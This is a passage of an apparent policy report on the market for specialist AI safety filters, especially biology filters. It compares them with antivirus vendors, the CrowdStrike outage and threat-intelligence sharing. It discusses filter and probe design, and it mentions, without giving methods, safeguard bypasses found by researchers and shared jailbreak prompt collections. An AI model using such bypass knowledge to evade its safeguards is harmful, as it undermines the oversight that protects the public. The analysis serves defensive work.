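It is unclear how much of this Microsoft caused. AV-Comparatives does not attribute it to Microsoft, and a count of products doesn't show how many customers each vendor lost or how far prices fell. Several vendors already gave away basic protection before 2012, so charging for it would have been difficult even without Microsoft. At most, the evidence shows that built-in protection did not eliminate the specialists, and that many of the survivors depend on a few shared engines.

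Large organisations provide clearer evidence of demand. Many of them pay CrowdStrike for protection even though they could use Microsoft's. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update caused outages that showed how many important services relied on its product.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many of the crashed machines belonged to organisations that run critical services. The outage grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut off access to healthcare and banking (Insurance Journal, 2024).

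CrowdStrike's program, called a sensor, receives two kinds of update. The first is new versions of the sensor software. CrowdStrike already released these in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update was of the second kind, Rapid Response Content, which is data that describes suspicious behaviour, much as a signature file describes malware. CrowdStrike sent this data out without staging it, and customers could not delay it.

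The fault dated from February, when CrowdStrike added a feature to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The feature's specification listed 21 pieces of information for the sensor to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every test used a wildcard, which accepts anything, for the 21st item, so the sensor never checked that item. The first updates that CrowdStrike sent to customers also used a wildcard there.

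The July 19 update contained the first rule that needed the 21st item. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the update because the checker was also written for a list of 21. When sensors tried to read the missing item, they read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. It also loads early during startup, so many computers crashed again when restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand.

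CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Ten days after the outage, about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online. Macs and Linux machines kept working because they don't use the faulty file.

CrowdStrike then corrected the mismatch and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading it. It added tests that use every item in the list, and began testing each new piece of content in the part of the sensor that reads it. It now sends new content to a small group of machines first, then to larger and larger groups, pausing after each to check for crashes or a jump in false positives. Customers can choose when and where to install new content. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review its code.

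Releasing the file in stages would have limited the damage even if every other check had failed. If CrowdStrike had sent it first to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, and stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The whole episode took less than an hour and a half, so the delay need not be long, and a filter supplier that has to respond to a new danger within hours still has time for a small first stage.

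### How far the comparison holds

Malware is safer to share than dangerous biological information. A laboratory can keep a malicious file on an isolated computer, and the file becomes less useful to attackers once many products recognise it. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous works just as well after every filter can detect it, because filters block it only in the models they screen. So a tester of biology filters can't give vendors all the samples, as AV-TEST does, and SecureBio gives companies only summary scores. A supplier that disputes a result needs another way to challenge it, so the tester could let one vetted reviewer from the supplier read the disputed cases on the tester's premises, without taking copies.

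Malware is also easier to label. An analyst can run a file on an isolated computer and watch it steal passwords, whereas experts often disagree about how to label a dual-use request. Antivirus vendors have disputed cases too, such as programs that some people install deliberately and others consider a nuisance. They call these potentially unwanted applications. ClamAV keeps the signatures for them separate and leaves those signatures off by default, so each customer can decide whether to use them. A specialist filter could do something similar by reporting disputed topics separately from clear hazards. The developer could then block the disputed topics for the public but not for users with trusted access.

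Antivirus companies have survived competition from Microsoft, but this is only limited encouragement for filter suppliers. Windows users who distrust its built-in protection can install another product without Microsoft's approval, whereas users of a closed AI model can't add a filter inside the developer's service. The supplier therefore has to sell to the developer, which is also its main competitor. Companies do buy from competitors, as Bitdefender's licences show, but Bitdefender could also build its reputation by selling directly to the public.

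The comparison with antivirus software works best for smart contracts and for lists of known hazardous sequences, which resemble virus signatures, and worst for ordinary conversation about biology. But the lessons about testing and updates apply whatever the filter looks for.

The Qihoo case is a reason to check that the filter in service is the one that passed the test. A hash makes this possible, because changing even one byte of the filter's weights produces a different hash. The tester can publish the hash of the filter it tested, and the developer can compare it with the hash of the copy it runs. The tester should also record the threshold and any written policy, since changing either can alter the verdicts without changing the hash.

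VirusTotal's conditions would also suit a service that compared AI filters. Suppliers would have to contribute a filter and pass an independent test before they could see other filters' verdicts. Unlike VirusTotal, the service could not be open to everyone, because an attacker could use it to test requests against the filters before sending them to a model.

Developers can learn from the CrowdStrike outage to treat changes to data as carefully as changes to software. Editing one sentence of a guard model's written policy can change what it blocks for every user, so a new policy should go through the same stages as a new classifier. CrowdStrike's wildcard also suggests a check on the test cases. For each part of the hazard definition, at least one case should have a verdict that depends on that part. Testers can find the parts that lack such a case by deleting each part in turn and seeing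 whether any verdict changes.

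## Sharing threat information between competitors

Antivirus companies exchange samples of malware, and the wider security industry has spent more than 25 years building ways to exchange descriptions of attacks. Filter suppliers could use similar arrangements to warn each other about dangers their filters miss.

*Commercial threat intelligence* (2020) describes threat intelligence as information about attackers that helps defenders adapt their protection. Much of it consists of indicators of compromise, which are traces of known attacks that software can check for automatically, such as an internet address, a domain name or the hash of a malicious file. The rest is written reports on how particular groups of attackers work, which people have to read.

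### Sharing centres and formats

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a membership body through which organisations in one sector warn each other about attacks. The US government began encouraging industries to set them up in 1998, and banks, power companies and hospitals now have their own. A bank that discovers an attack reports it to the centre. Analysts there check the report, remove the bank's name if necessary and alert the other members. Each warning usually carries a colour showing how widely recipients may share it, from red (only the people in the conversation) to clear (anyone).

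A bank loses little by sharing its list of malicious internet addresses with competitors, because hardly any customers choose a bank for that list. A filter supplier would lose more, because it sells its knowledge of the hazard.

ISACs also need funding. The Multi-State ISAC serves state and local governments, which have had to do more to defend themselves since federal support for the centre changed. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) describes a trial in which such governments use OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first. The trial involves an AI developer helping a centre's members rather than AI developers warning each other.

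Members that use the same format can exchange indicators automatically. The most common format is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). A STIX indicator is a record containing a pattern to look for and the date from which it applies. It can also include an expiry date, a confidence score and the identity of its creator. Other STIX records describe attackers or malware and link them to the indicators. If an indicator turns out to be wrong, its creator can issue a new version marked as revoked, and members' software can then stop using it.

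A common format doesn't ensure that people share anything useful. For *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024) collected about six million STIX records from ten public sources. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90% of them. Only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule that security software could use to detect an attack, and 19% of the records about attackers contained incorrect information. STIX can hold detailed knowledge, but people mostly used it for simple lists. Filter suppliers would probably do the same, since a list takes much less effort to share than an explanation of why a request is dangerous.

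### How little the feeds overlap

A feed is a continually updated supply of indicators. In *Reading the Tea leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) proposed ways to compare feeds, including how much each lists that no other does, how soon it lists a threat, how much of the total threat it covers and how often it is wrong. They applied these measures to public and commercial feeds and found that the data had serious limitations for its intended purpose.

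Paying more does not clearly solve the problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors that many organisations cannot afford. The vendors' indicators hardly overlapped with each other or with those in four large free feeds. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. When both vendors listed an indicator, the second listed it about a month after the first on average, by which time an attacker could easily have moved to a new address.

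An overlap of 2.5% to 4.0% is worrying because, on a rough calculation, it would mean that each vendor sees only a few per cent of what these attackers do. If vendor B is equally likely to find an indicator whether or not vendor A has found it, the share of A's indicators in B's feed should match the share of all indicators that B finds. The true coverage could be higher if the vendors watch different regions or industries, because their finds would then overlap less than chance predicts. Errors would also reduce the overlap, since two vendors are unlikely to list the same harmless address by mistake.

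Disagreement between two suppliers' filters doesn't prove that they complement each other, since one may be wrong more often. Buyers should ask how long each supplier took to cover the dangers that both now catch.

The market may not reward suppliers for good coverage. In 14 interviews, Bouwman and colleagues found that customers seemed less concerned about gaps in coverage than about saving their analysts' time, and mostly judged vendors informally. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but these priorities make sense, because an analyst notices a badly written report at once and may never learn about a missing indicator. An AI developer could likewise choose a filter because it is easy to install and raises few false alarms, and overlook what it fails to catch.

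During the pandemic, more than 4,000 volunteers joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which published a free list of malicious domains. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, found that most of what it collected was already in existing sources. The coalition checked submissions automatically against VirusTotal, which kept false alarms low but rejected many domains that volunteers had found themselves. As a result, the list shifted towards ordinary phishing. Existing abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4% of the domains on the full list, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19, so the small specialised part had a higher proportion of new domains.

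A group of filter suppliers could make the same mistake if it added a new danger to its shared list only after several filters had flagged it. That rule would exclude the dangers that most filters miss. Experts would have to examine each proposed entry instead, which is slower and more expensive than counting how many filters flagged it.

### Databases of known images

Online platforms share lists of hashes of known child sexual abuse images and terrorist material, even though they compete for users. A platform hashes each upload and checks the result against the list. Ordinary hashes miss altered copies, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Perceptual hashes catch more copies but carry a small risk of matching a different image.

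For child abuse material, a specialist body usually decides what goes on the hash list. Analysts at Britain's Internet Watch Foundation judge images against UK law, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children maintains lists in the United States. Platforms can use the hashes without possessing the images.

Deciding what counts as terrorist material is harder, because the same video may be propaganda on one page and evidence in a news report on another. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, lets member companies add hashes of material that fits its agreed categories to a shared list. Each member decides under its own rules whether to remove a match. Members can dispute an entry, but a company that has only the hash can't judge the material until a copy appears on its service. A user whose post is removed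 can't see the list and normally has to appeal to the platform that removed it.

Correcting such an entry is still fairly simple because every company's list refers to the same file. If an analyst decides that the image is lawful, deleting its hash corrects the error for every company that updates its list. A verdict on a conversation is much harder to share. Two people rarely type the same long conversation, so a hash of one would almost never match another. The verdict may also depend on who the user is, what they asked earlier and which dual-use requests each developer allows. A developer would have to hand over the conversation for a competitor to check the verdict.

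Lists of hazardous DNA sequences are closer to image databases, because a sequence is the same wherever it appears. SecureDNA, the screening service that the SecureMaxx team used, encrypts the comparison so that the service doesn't see the customer's sequence and the customer doesn't see the list. Suppliers could share such a list through a common service without giving each other copies, but they would still have to agree on what belongs on it.

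### What AI developers exchange

The leading US developers share information about dangers through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three subjects it covers: weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

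The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that get past safeguards, and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop test sets and guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. This guidance and the test sets are close to a shared hazard definition, so part of what an outside specialist might sell already exists in some form inside the Forum.

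The agreement restricts what a member may do with information it receives. Permitted uses include improving safeguards, testing models and generating synthetic training data to fix known safety gaps, according to the Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The brief does not specify whether developers may pass the information to companies that build filters for them. Any supplier that expects to learn from the Forum's exchange should settle this before signing a contract.

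It is hard to judge how well the exchange works. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but doesn't state in its updates how many items members shared, how quickly they shared them or who contributed most. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

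The Forum also has few members. In June 2026, its director told a congressional subcommittee that it had six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so specialist suppliers would have to wait. They may have a better chance through its plan to host and distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

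Commercial interests can encourage sharing as well as prevent it. *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (Roya News, April 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working through the Forum against Chinese competitors who extract results from their models. That practice harms all three companies, but they have less reason to help each other when a weak filter embarrasses only the company that runs it.

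The White House proposed an ISAC for AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but the status of that proposal is unclear. A year later, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) still argued for a national centre to combine information about AI threats. In October 2026 a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, assigned an official to set up ways of reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In November the task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes (*AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). The federal cybersecurity agency, which has long worked with such companies, is not part of the task force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*,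 2026) that the agency's absence could cause the task force to falter.

Reporting incidents to the government also differs from sharing warnings with competitors. The Forum argues in its brief that companies will share less if a voluntary warning can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum represents companies that would rather avoid such duties, but the argument is plausible. An engineer who notices a strange pattern in what a filter misses may want to ask other companies about it before anyone knows whether it is an incident.

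### What filter makers could exchange

Hazard definitions would be the most valuable thing for suppliers to exchange, but a leak would be dangerous, and suppliers that adopted the same definition would have the same gaps. A supplier could instead tell the others in confidence about a topic it had found missing, and let each write its own entry. This would reveal less than exchanging whole definitions and preserve some of the differences between the filters.

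When a supplier finds a new kind of request that its filter misses, it could warn other suppliers and help them fix their own filters within days. If the warning leaked before they had done so, it would help attackers. The best evidence is usually a real conversation, but the supplier may never have seen it, and the developer shouldn't share a user's conversation. Synthetic versions would protect the user but would still reveal how to get past the filters. The group sharing warnings would therefore have to be small, and it should record who receives each one.

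Suppliers could share their test results as a miss rate for each theme, without revealing any prompts or conversations. They could then see which themes are difficult for everyone and work on those first. But competitors could show each supplier's weaknesses to customers, and an attacker who obtained the results would know which themes to try first. A tester such as SecureBio could instead collect the results and tell suppliers only which themes most filters handle badly.

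**Account signals.** A person whom one developer has banned for seeking a weapon can open an account with another, so a shared warning could prevent harm. Sharing these warnings could also do the most damage to an innocent person. In the earlier example, a filter flagged 95 harmful turns and about 1,000 harmless ones out of a million. Suppose each flagged turn came from a different account, and reviewers confirmed 90% of the true flags and, by mistake, 2% of the false ones. The developer would share warnings about roughly 86 dangerous accounts and 20 innocent ones. Nearly one warning in five would be wrong, and a scientist wrongly named might lose access to every leading model at once.

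Hashing users' email addresses would offer little protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them and look for matches. Developers would do better to share only the most serious cases, after human review, and to give each warning an expiry date and a way to appeal. The recipient should treat a warning as a reason to look more closely at the account, and decide for itself whether to ban it.

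Free-riding affects all four kinds of exchange. If ten suppliers each find one gap and share it, each ends up knowing about all ten. But a supplier that shares nothing still learns about the other nine, and keeps its own discovery as a selling point. The group could require contributions, as VirusTotal does, but it should not simply count submissions, or members will submit trivial ones. A better test, suggested by Li and colleagues' measures, is how many correct entries a member supplied that nobody else had. Even this could exclude a small specialist that makes one important discovery a year, so the group might let such members pay a fee instead.

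### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives legal protection to American companies that share information about cyberattacks. A company that follows the Act's rules can't be sued for sharing threat indicators or defensive measures with other companies or the federal government. The Act also provides an antitrust exemption, exempts information that companies give the government from public-records requests, and limits regulators' use of that information against the companies that shared it. In return, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

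As of December 5, 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire on December 11, a deadline set by a temporary funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Congress has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*). A coalition of 35 industry groups wants Congress to keep the protections (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Business groups are seeking a ten-year renewal through the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate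 stalemate*).

If the Act expires, its protections will still cover information that companies shared while it was in force, but not anything they share afterwards. The Act is therefore a poor basis for a permanent exchange between filter makers, who would need rules on whether to keep sharing whenever it lapsed.

Even a ten-year renewal might do little for biology filters. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as something that could harm an information system or the data on it. An internet address used in an attack on a water company clearly qualifies, but a request for help with a pathogen probably doesn't, because it threatens people rather than computers or data. It is less clear whether the Act covers a method of getting past a safety classifier. The Act covers ways of defeating a "security control", but it defines such controls as protections for systems and data, which may not include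 a filter that stops a model from giving dangerous advice. Suppliers of cybersecurity filters could rely on the Act for some of their exchanges, while biology suppliers would need either a new law or contracts that specify who bears the risk.

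## Who would pay and what each side would want

A developer should buy a specialist filter if the harm it would prevent is worth more than everything the filter would cost. The fee is only part of that cost. The developer also loses some legitimate use when the filter blocks harmless requests, its engineers have to connect and test the filter, and it may have to hold back a new model until the filter is ready. If *p* is the amount by which the filter lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident, and *H* is what an incident would cost, the purchase makes sense when

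*pH* > lost use + fee + delay + integration.

If the developer already has a filter, *p* depends on how many of that filter's misses the new one would catch.

### What a $3 million team would cost each developer

Suppose a specialist team costs $3 million a year and charges just enough to cover that. It could serve one developer or five. The figures below are illustrative and leave out computing power, which can cost far more than the team.

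| Yearly cost to each developer | One customer | Five customers |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $3.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Integration and testing | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Lost legitimate use | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Delay to new models | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Total | $4.0 million | $1.6 million |

If an incident would cost a developer $1 billion in lost sales and legal bills, a developer that is the filter's only customer breaks even when the filter lowers the yearly chance of an incident by 0.4 percentage points. If five developers share the team, each breaks even at 0.16 percentage points. Nobody can measure changes that small, so developers have to rely on judgement. The saving from sharing would shrink a little if each customer needed its own support staff. If that support cost $0.5 million per customer, the fee would be $3.5 million for one developer and $1.1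 million for each of five.

The public may have much more to lose than the developer. Suppose an incident would cost the public $100 billion and the developer $1 billion, and a filter lowers the yearly chance of an incident by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the filter saves the public $100 million a year and the developer $1 million. A developer that considers only its own losses would turn the filter down if it cost more than $1 million a year.

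Developers bear some of the cost of weak safeguards, even when nobody has been harmed. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, and the restrictions lasted for weeks. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that, according to Anthropic, the government's concerns followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Losing its best models for that long almost certainly cost Anthropic more than $3 million. But the researchers might have found a way past an outside supplier's filter too.

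Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes harmless requests that set off the safeguards and sessions that stopped mid-task. Even after the August revision, the system sent queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers still couldn't use Fable 5 for their work.

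A supplier might therefore find it easier to sell precision than extra detection. Drug companies are valuable customers, and a filter that let more of their work through on launch day would bring in revenue the developer could measure. But the supplier would have to be quick, since Anthropic narrowed its own filter in several weeks without needing to buy one.

### Why large developers may build their own

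A large developer already has engineers who build classifiers, so it would not have to hire the whole $3 million team. If it needed only a few biologists, at a total cost of $1 million, it would pay slightly less than the $1.1 million that a one-fifth share of the outside team would cost, including integration. It could also see from its own traffic what users ask and what its filter gets wrong, as Anthropic did when news events set off its nuclear classifier.

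Computing power gives developers a bigger advantage. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ways for Anthropic to detect requests about biological weapons. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running the model. A linear probe, which reuses numbers the model has already computed, added about 0.1% and performed about as well as a separate classifier that added 2%. A detector made by retraining only the main model's last layer added about 4% and slightly outperformed the separate classifier that added 25%. Nobody had yet tried to attack these detectors directly, and the figures for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative because the model's true size is confidential.

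Anthropic has since put this approach into service. The first version of its constitutional classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a specialised AI chip that surveys how developers screen traffic. Anthropic puts the extra cost of the next version, a cascade with a probe as its first stage, at about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges when Anthropic ran it on live traffic without letting it block anything, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first version.

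Google has found similar savings. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a large language model did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A probe that passed only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Google now uses such probes in the public version of Gemini.

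The cost of a cascade is roughly *c*₁ + *sc*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of running each stage on all traffic and *s* is the share that reaches the second. If a developer spends $1 billion a year running its models, a separate classifier that adds 25% would cost $250 million a year to run on all traffic. If a probe that adds 0.1% screened the traffic first and passed on 5% of it, the two stages would cost $13.5 million. The supplier's fee is small compared with either figure, so a developer should care more about how much traffic an outside filter has to process than about the fee.

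An outside supplier could still provide the second stage, but it would depend on the developer's probe to keep the cost down. Anthropic's second stage combines a separate classifier with another probe, because the two pick up partly different signs of harm. A supplier without access to the model's internals could provide only the classifier, and the developer would have to combine its score with the second probe's.

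### The supplier's position

The supplier would have very few possible customers among the largest developers. Six companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum in June. If one of five customers left, the other four would each pay $0.75 million instead of $0.6 million, and if one of two left, the other's fee would double. Customers would know this and could demand a low price. A developer might also learn enough from the supplier's hazard definition to build its own filter when the contract ended.

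Buyers can't easily tell a good filter from a bad one, which can drive good suppliers out of the market. Suppose a good filter is worth $4 million to a developer and costs $3 million to make, while a bad one is worth nothing and costs very little to make. If the developer thinks either is equally likely, it will pay at most $2 million. The good supplier can't cover its costs at that price and leaves, so only bad filters remain. A hidden test run by a third party would solve much of this problem by letting the good supplier prove its quality, which a press release such as the one for Sentinel could not do.

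A filter's track record won't prove much either. If a developer faces a 2% chance of a serious incident each year, it has a 90% chance of getting through five years without one. A filter that halves the risk raises that to 95%. Five years without an incident are therefore almost as likely without the filter as with it, so a finance director will have little evidence of what the company got for its money.

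A supplier can't show that it has prevented any attacks just by counting the suspicious users it catches. In September 2026, Anthropic said that over 30 days it had found about 35 "distinct research efforts" with potentially concerning activity. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company couldn't be certain whether the people involved intended harm, and that those in its five published case studies were working scientists. Some of the people involved may still have been dangerous.

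The contract can make matters worse if it ties the supplier's fee to the wrong measure, such as the number of flags. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold caught only three more harmful turns but raised about nine times as many flags. A supplier paid per flag could therefore earn about nine times as much by making that change.

Penalties can lead the supplier to flag too much or too little. The lower threshold prevents one miss for every 3,000 extra false alarms, so the supplier will prefer it only if a miss costs it more than 3,000 times as much as a false alarm. Users complain about false alarms, while most misses go unnoticed. A contract that penalised both in live traffic would therefore mostly penalise false alarms, and the supplier would flag too little. If the supplier had to pay heavily after a public incident but nothing for false alarms, it would flag too much.

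A fixed fee avoids both problems but gives the supplier little reason to improve the filter. The developer could add a bonus that depends on the rates of both misses and false alarms, measured as in the acceptance test. Before the supplier tunes the filter, it and the developer should also agree on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

### When developers fund biosecurity companies

OpenAI has invested in two biosecurity companies that might one day supply or test filters. In October 2025 it joined Founders Fund and Lux Capital in investing $30 million in Valthos, according to OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Valthos to Counter AI-Driven Biosecurity Threats* (2025). Some later accounts, including Miami Herald's *OpenAI's new AI offers defense against biological threats*, attribute the whole $30 million to OpenAI. In November OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, according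 to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025).

Neither Valthos nor Red Queen Bio appears to sell a filter for AI conversations. Valthos is developing software to detect biological threats. Red Queen Bio plans to map the threats that AI could create and prepare medical countermeasures in advance, according to TechInformed. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Red Queen Bio on the investment, says the company works with frontier AI developers, so it already has relationships with possible customers.

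In an interview carried by LexisNexis, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said OpenAI wanted to make the wider ecosystem more resilient. That is a reasonable aim, and companies like Red Queen Bio and Valthos may struggle to find other investors who care about the problem. But an investment creates a longer tie than a fee, because the developer profits if the company it funds grows. If either company began selling filters, OpenAI's competitors might hesitate to show it their conversations or weaknesses. The filter company would also have a reason to go easy on OpenAI in public assessments, especially if it needed more money soon.

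SecureBio has a milder form of the same conflict. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, awarded $17.2 million to the SecureBio division that looks for disease outbreaks, while another division tests OpenAI's models. The testers published serious criticisms of GPT-5.5's safeguards while the grant was still undecided, which is good evidence that they did not hold back criticism to get the money. It doesn't rule out the testers gradually becoming more lenient without anyone asking them to.

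Buyers should expect disclosure at a minimum. If a developer owns shares in a supplier, the supplier should also keep other customers' information from that developer, and it should not hold the hidden test for a filter that the developer uses. These rules would still let developers fund research that others can use.

### Other possible customers

Smaller AI developers need outside help more than the largest ones do. Few could justify a $3 million team for one hazard, and the free guard models did badly in LatchBio's test. But smaller developers' models may be less capable, so each has less harm to prevent, and many of these developers would prefer a free filter with known faults to a good one at $0.6 million a year. A supplier could sell them a standard filter with little individual support and charge by volume.

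Companies that host open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) are another possible market. The host runs the model on its own servers, so it can put a filter between the user and the model. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model themselves can leave the filter out. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) makes the same point about biological models and adds that a developer can't recall a model after releasing it in full.

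A filter on a hosted copy still protects against people who lack the skill or the expensive hardware to run the model themselves. Its value to the host is limited, because anyone it blocks can try a competitor that doesn't screen. Hosts mostly offer the same models and compete on price, so few will voluntarily pay for a filter that makes their service less attractive.

Open weights remove one advantage that large developers have, because a supplier can study an open-weight model's internal activations as easily as its developer can. The supplier could train a probe for each popular open-weight model, and every host of that model could then use the same probe with almost no extra computation.

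Biological design tools are a better technical match for specialists, since most have no safeguards and a filter can check the sequences or targets that users enter. Carter and Butchello sort these tools into four risk levels and recommend full public release only for the lowest. For the others, the developer can host the tool and give users access through an API, which allows monitoring and keeps the safeguards in place. The developer can therefore admit users under less strict criteria than if it gave them the whole model.

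Many of these tools come from universities and earn nothing, which makes a filter hard to pay for. Carter and Butchello ask the organisations that fund the tools to provide free or low-cost computing for developers who manage access properly. The same funders could also pay for a filter. A shared platform hosting 20 tools would need only one contract and one set of tests, although the filter would have to handle each tool's inputs.

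Governments have the best reason to pay, since they are responsible for losses that developers leave out of their calculations. They could commission a filter and license it free to every developer, or refuse to buy AI services that lack one. They can also contribute secret information, as the NNSA did. But a government that paid for the filter would have considerable influence over what people may ask, so someone outside the government should be able to examine the hazard definition and publish how often the filter blocks harmless work.

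### Ways to create demand

A law could require developers to screen for specified hazards. It would do more good by setting a minimum standard for how well filters work than by making developers buy them from outside suppliers, because suppliers with guaranteed customers would have little reason to improve. Developers could then meet the standard with their own filters. This would disappoint suppliers, but the public would be no worse off if the tests were sound.

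The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends a private market of auditors, licensed by the US government, to enforce biosecurity safeguards for frontier models. The government would define the results that developers must achieve, and federal bodies would provide technical standards. This could help good suppliers by letting buyers see the quality of their filters. Developers might choose the most lenient auditor, so the government would have to check the auditors' work and withdraw licences. It should also stop auditors from selling filters to the companies they audit.

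Philanthropic donors could act sooner than either. A donor that spent $3 million on a hazard definition and a hidden test would help every developer, including those that build their own filters. Maintaining a filter is harder to fund with donations, because it needs updates for as long as people use the models and donors often prefer new projects. Donations would also subsidize wealthy developers that could easily pay for the work themselves.

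If the five developers bought the filter jointly, they would get the $0.6 million price in the example, but each would prefer the others to pay. A contract that took effect only when all five had signed would solve this problem, at least until one wanted to leave. The developers might do better to share only the definition and test cases and train their own classifiers, because the classifiers would then have fewer mistakes in common.

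An insurer could charge developers less if they use a good filter. Suppose a policy covers $100 million of losses and the filter lowers the yearly chance of a claim by 0.4 percentage points. The insurer would save an average of $0.4 million a year and could offer a discount of up to that amount, which would cover much of a $0.6 million filter fee but little of a $3 million one. With so few incidents, the insurer would have to estimate the reduction in risk from the same hidden tests as everyone else. Insurance is therefore more likely to reinforce a testing system than to create one.

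Of these, a legal standard with independent testing seems the most durable source of demand from large developers, because it doesn't depend on their goodwill. It would do less for biological design tools with no revenue, which would still need a donor or government to pay for their filters.

### Acquisitions of guardrail start-ups

Large security companies have bought several start-ups that make general guardrails. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. These products mainly help businesses keep their own AI applications from leaking data or obeying hostile instructions. Thousands of businesses need that protection, while only a few companies run models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

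These sales give investors a reason to back general guardrails, but they are weak evidence that anyone would pay as much for a biology filter. A specialist could try to sell through one of the large companies, as Bitdefender does with its antivirus engine. It might also be bought. A security company that bought it for its engineers could drop the biology product, and an AI developer that bought it could stop supplying competitors. Customers should therefore ask for the right to keep using the filter for a year or two after a sale, with updates to the hazard definition.

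### Trusted access as a substitute

A developer that loses business because its filter blocks scientists can vet the scientists instead of improving the filter. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations for information about themselves and their plans, and offers those that pass vetting the company's mainstream models for legitimate biological work. It directs those that need more biological capability to a separate model, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes less restricted access for selected institutions and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

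Trusted access reduces the value of a more precise filter. In the illustrative example, each developer loses $0.4 million of legitimate use a year. If vetted users account for three-quarters of that and trusted access restores their use, even a perfect filter could recover only the remaining $0.1 million. Suppliers face a threat similar to the one antivirus companies faced when Microsoft built protection into Windows.

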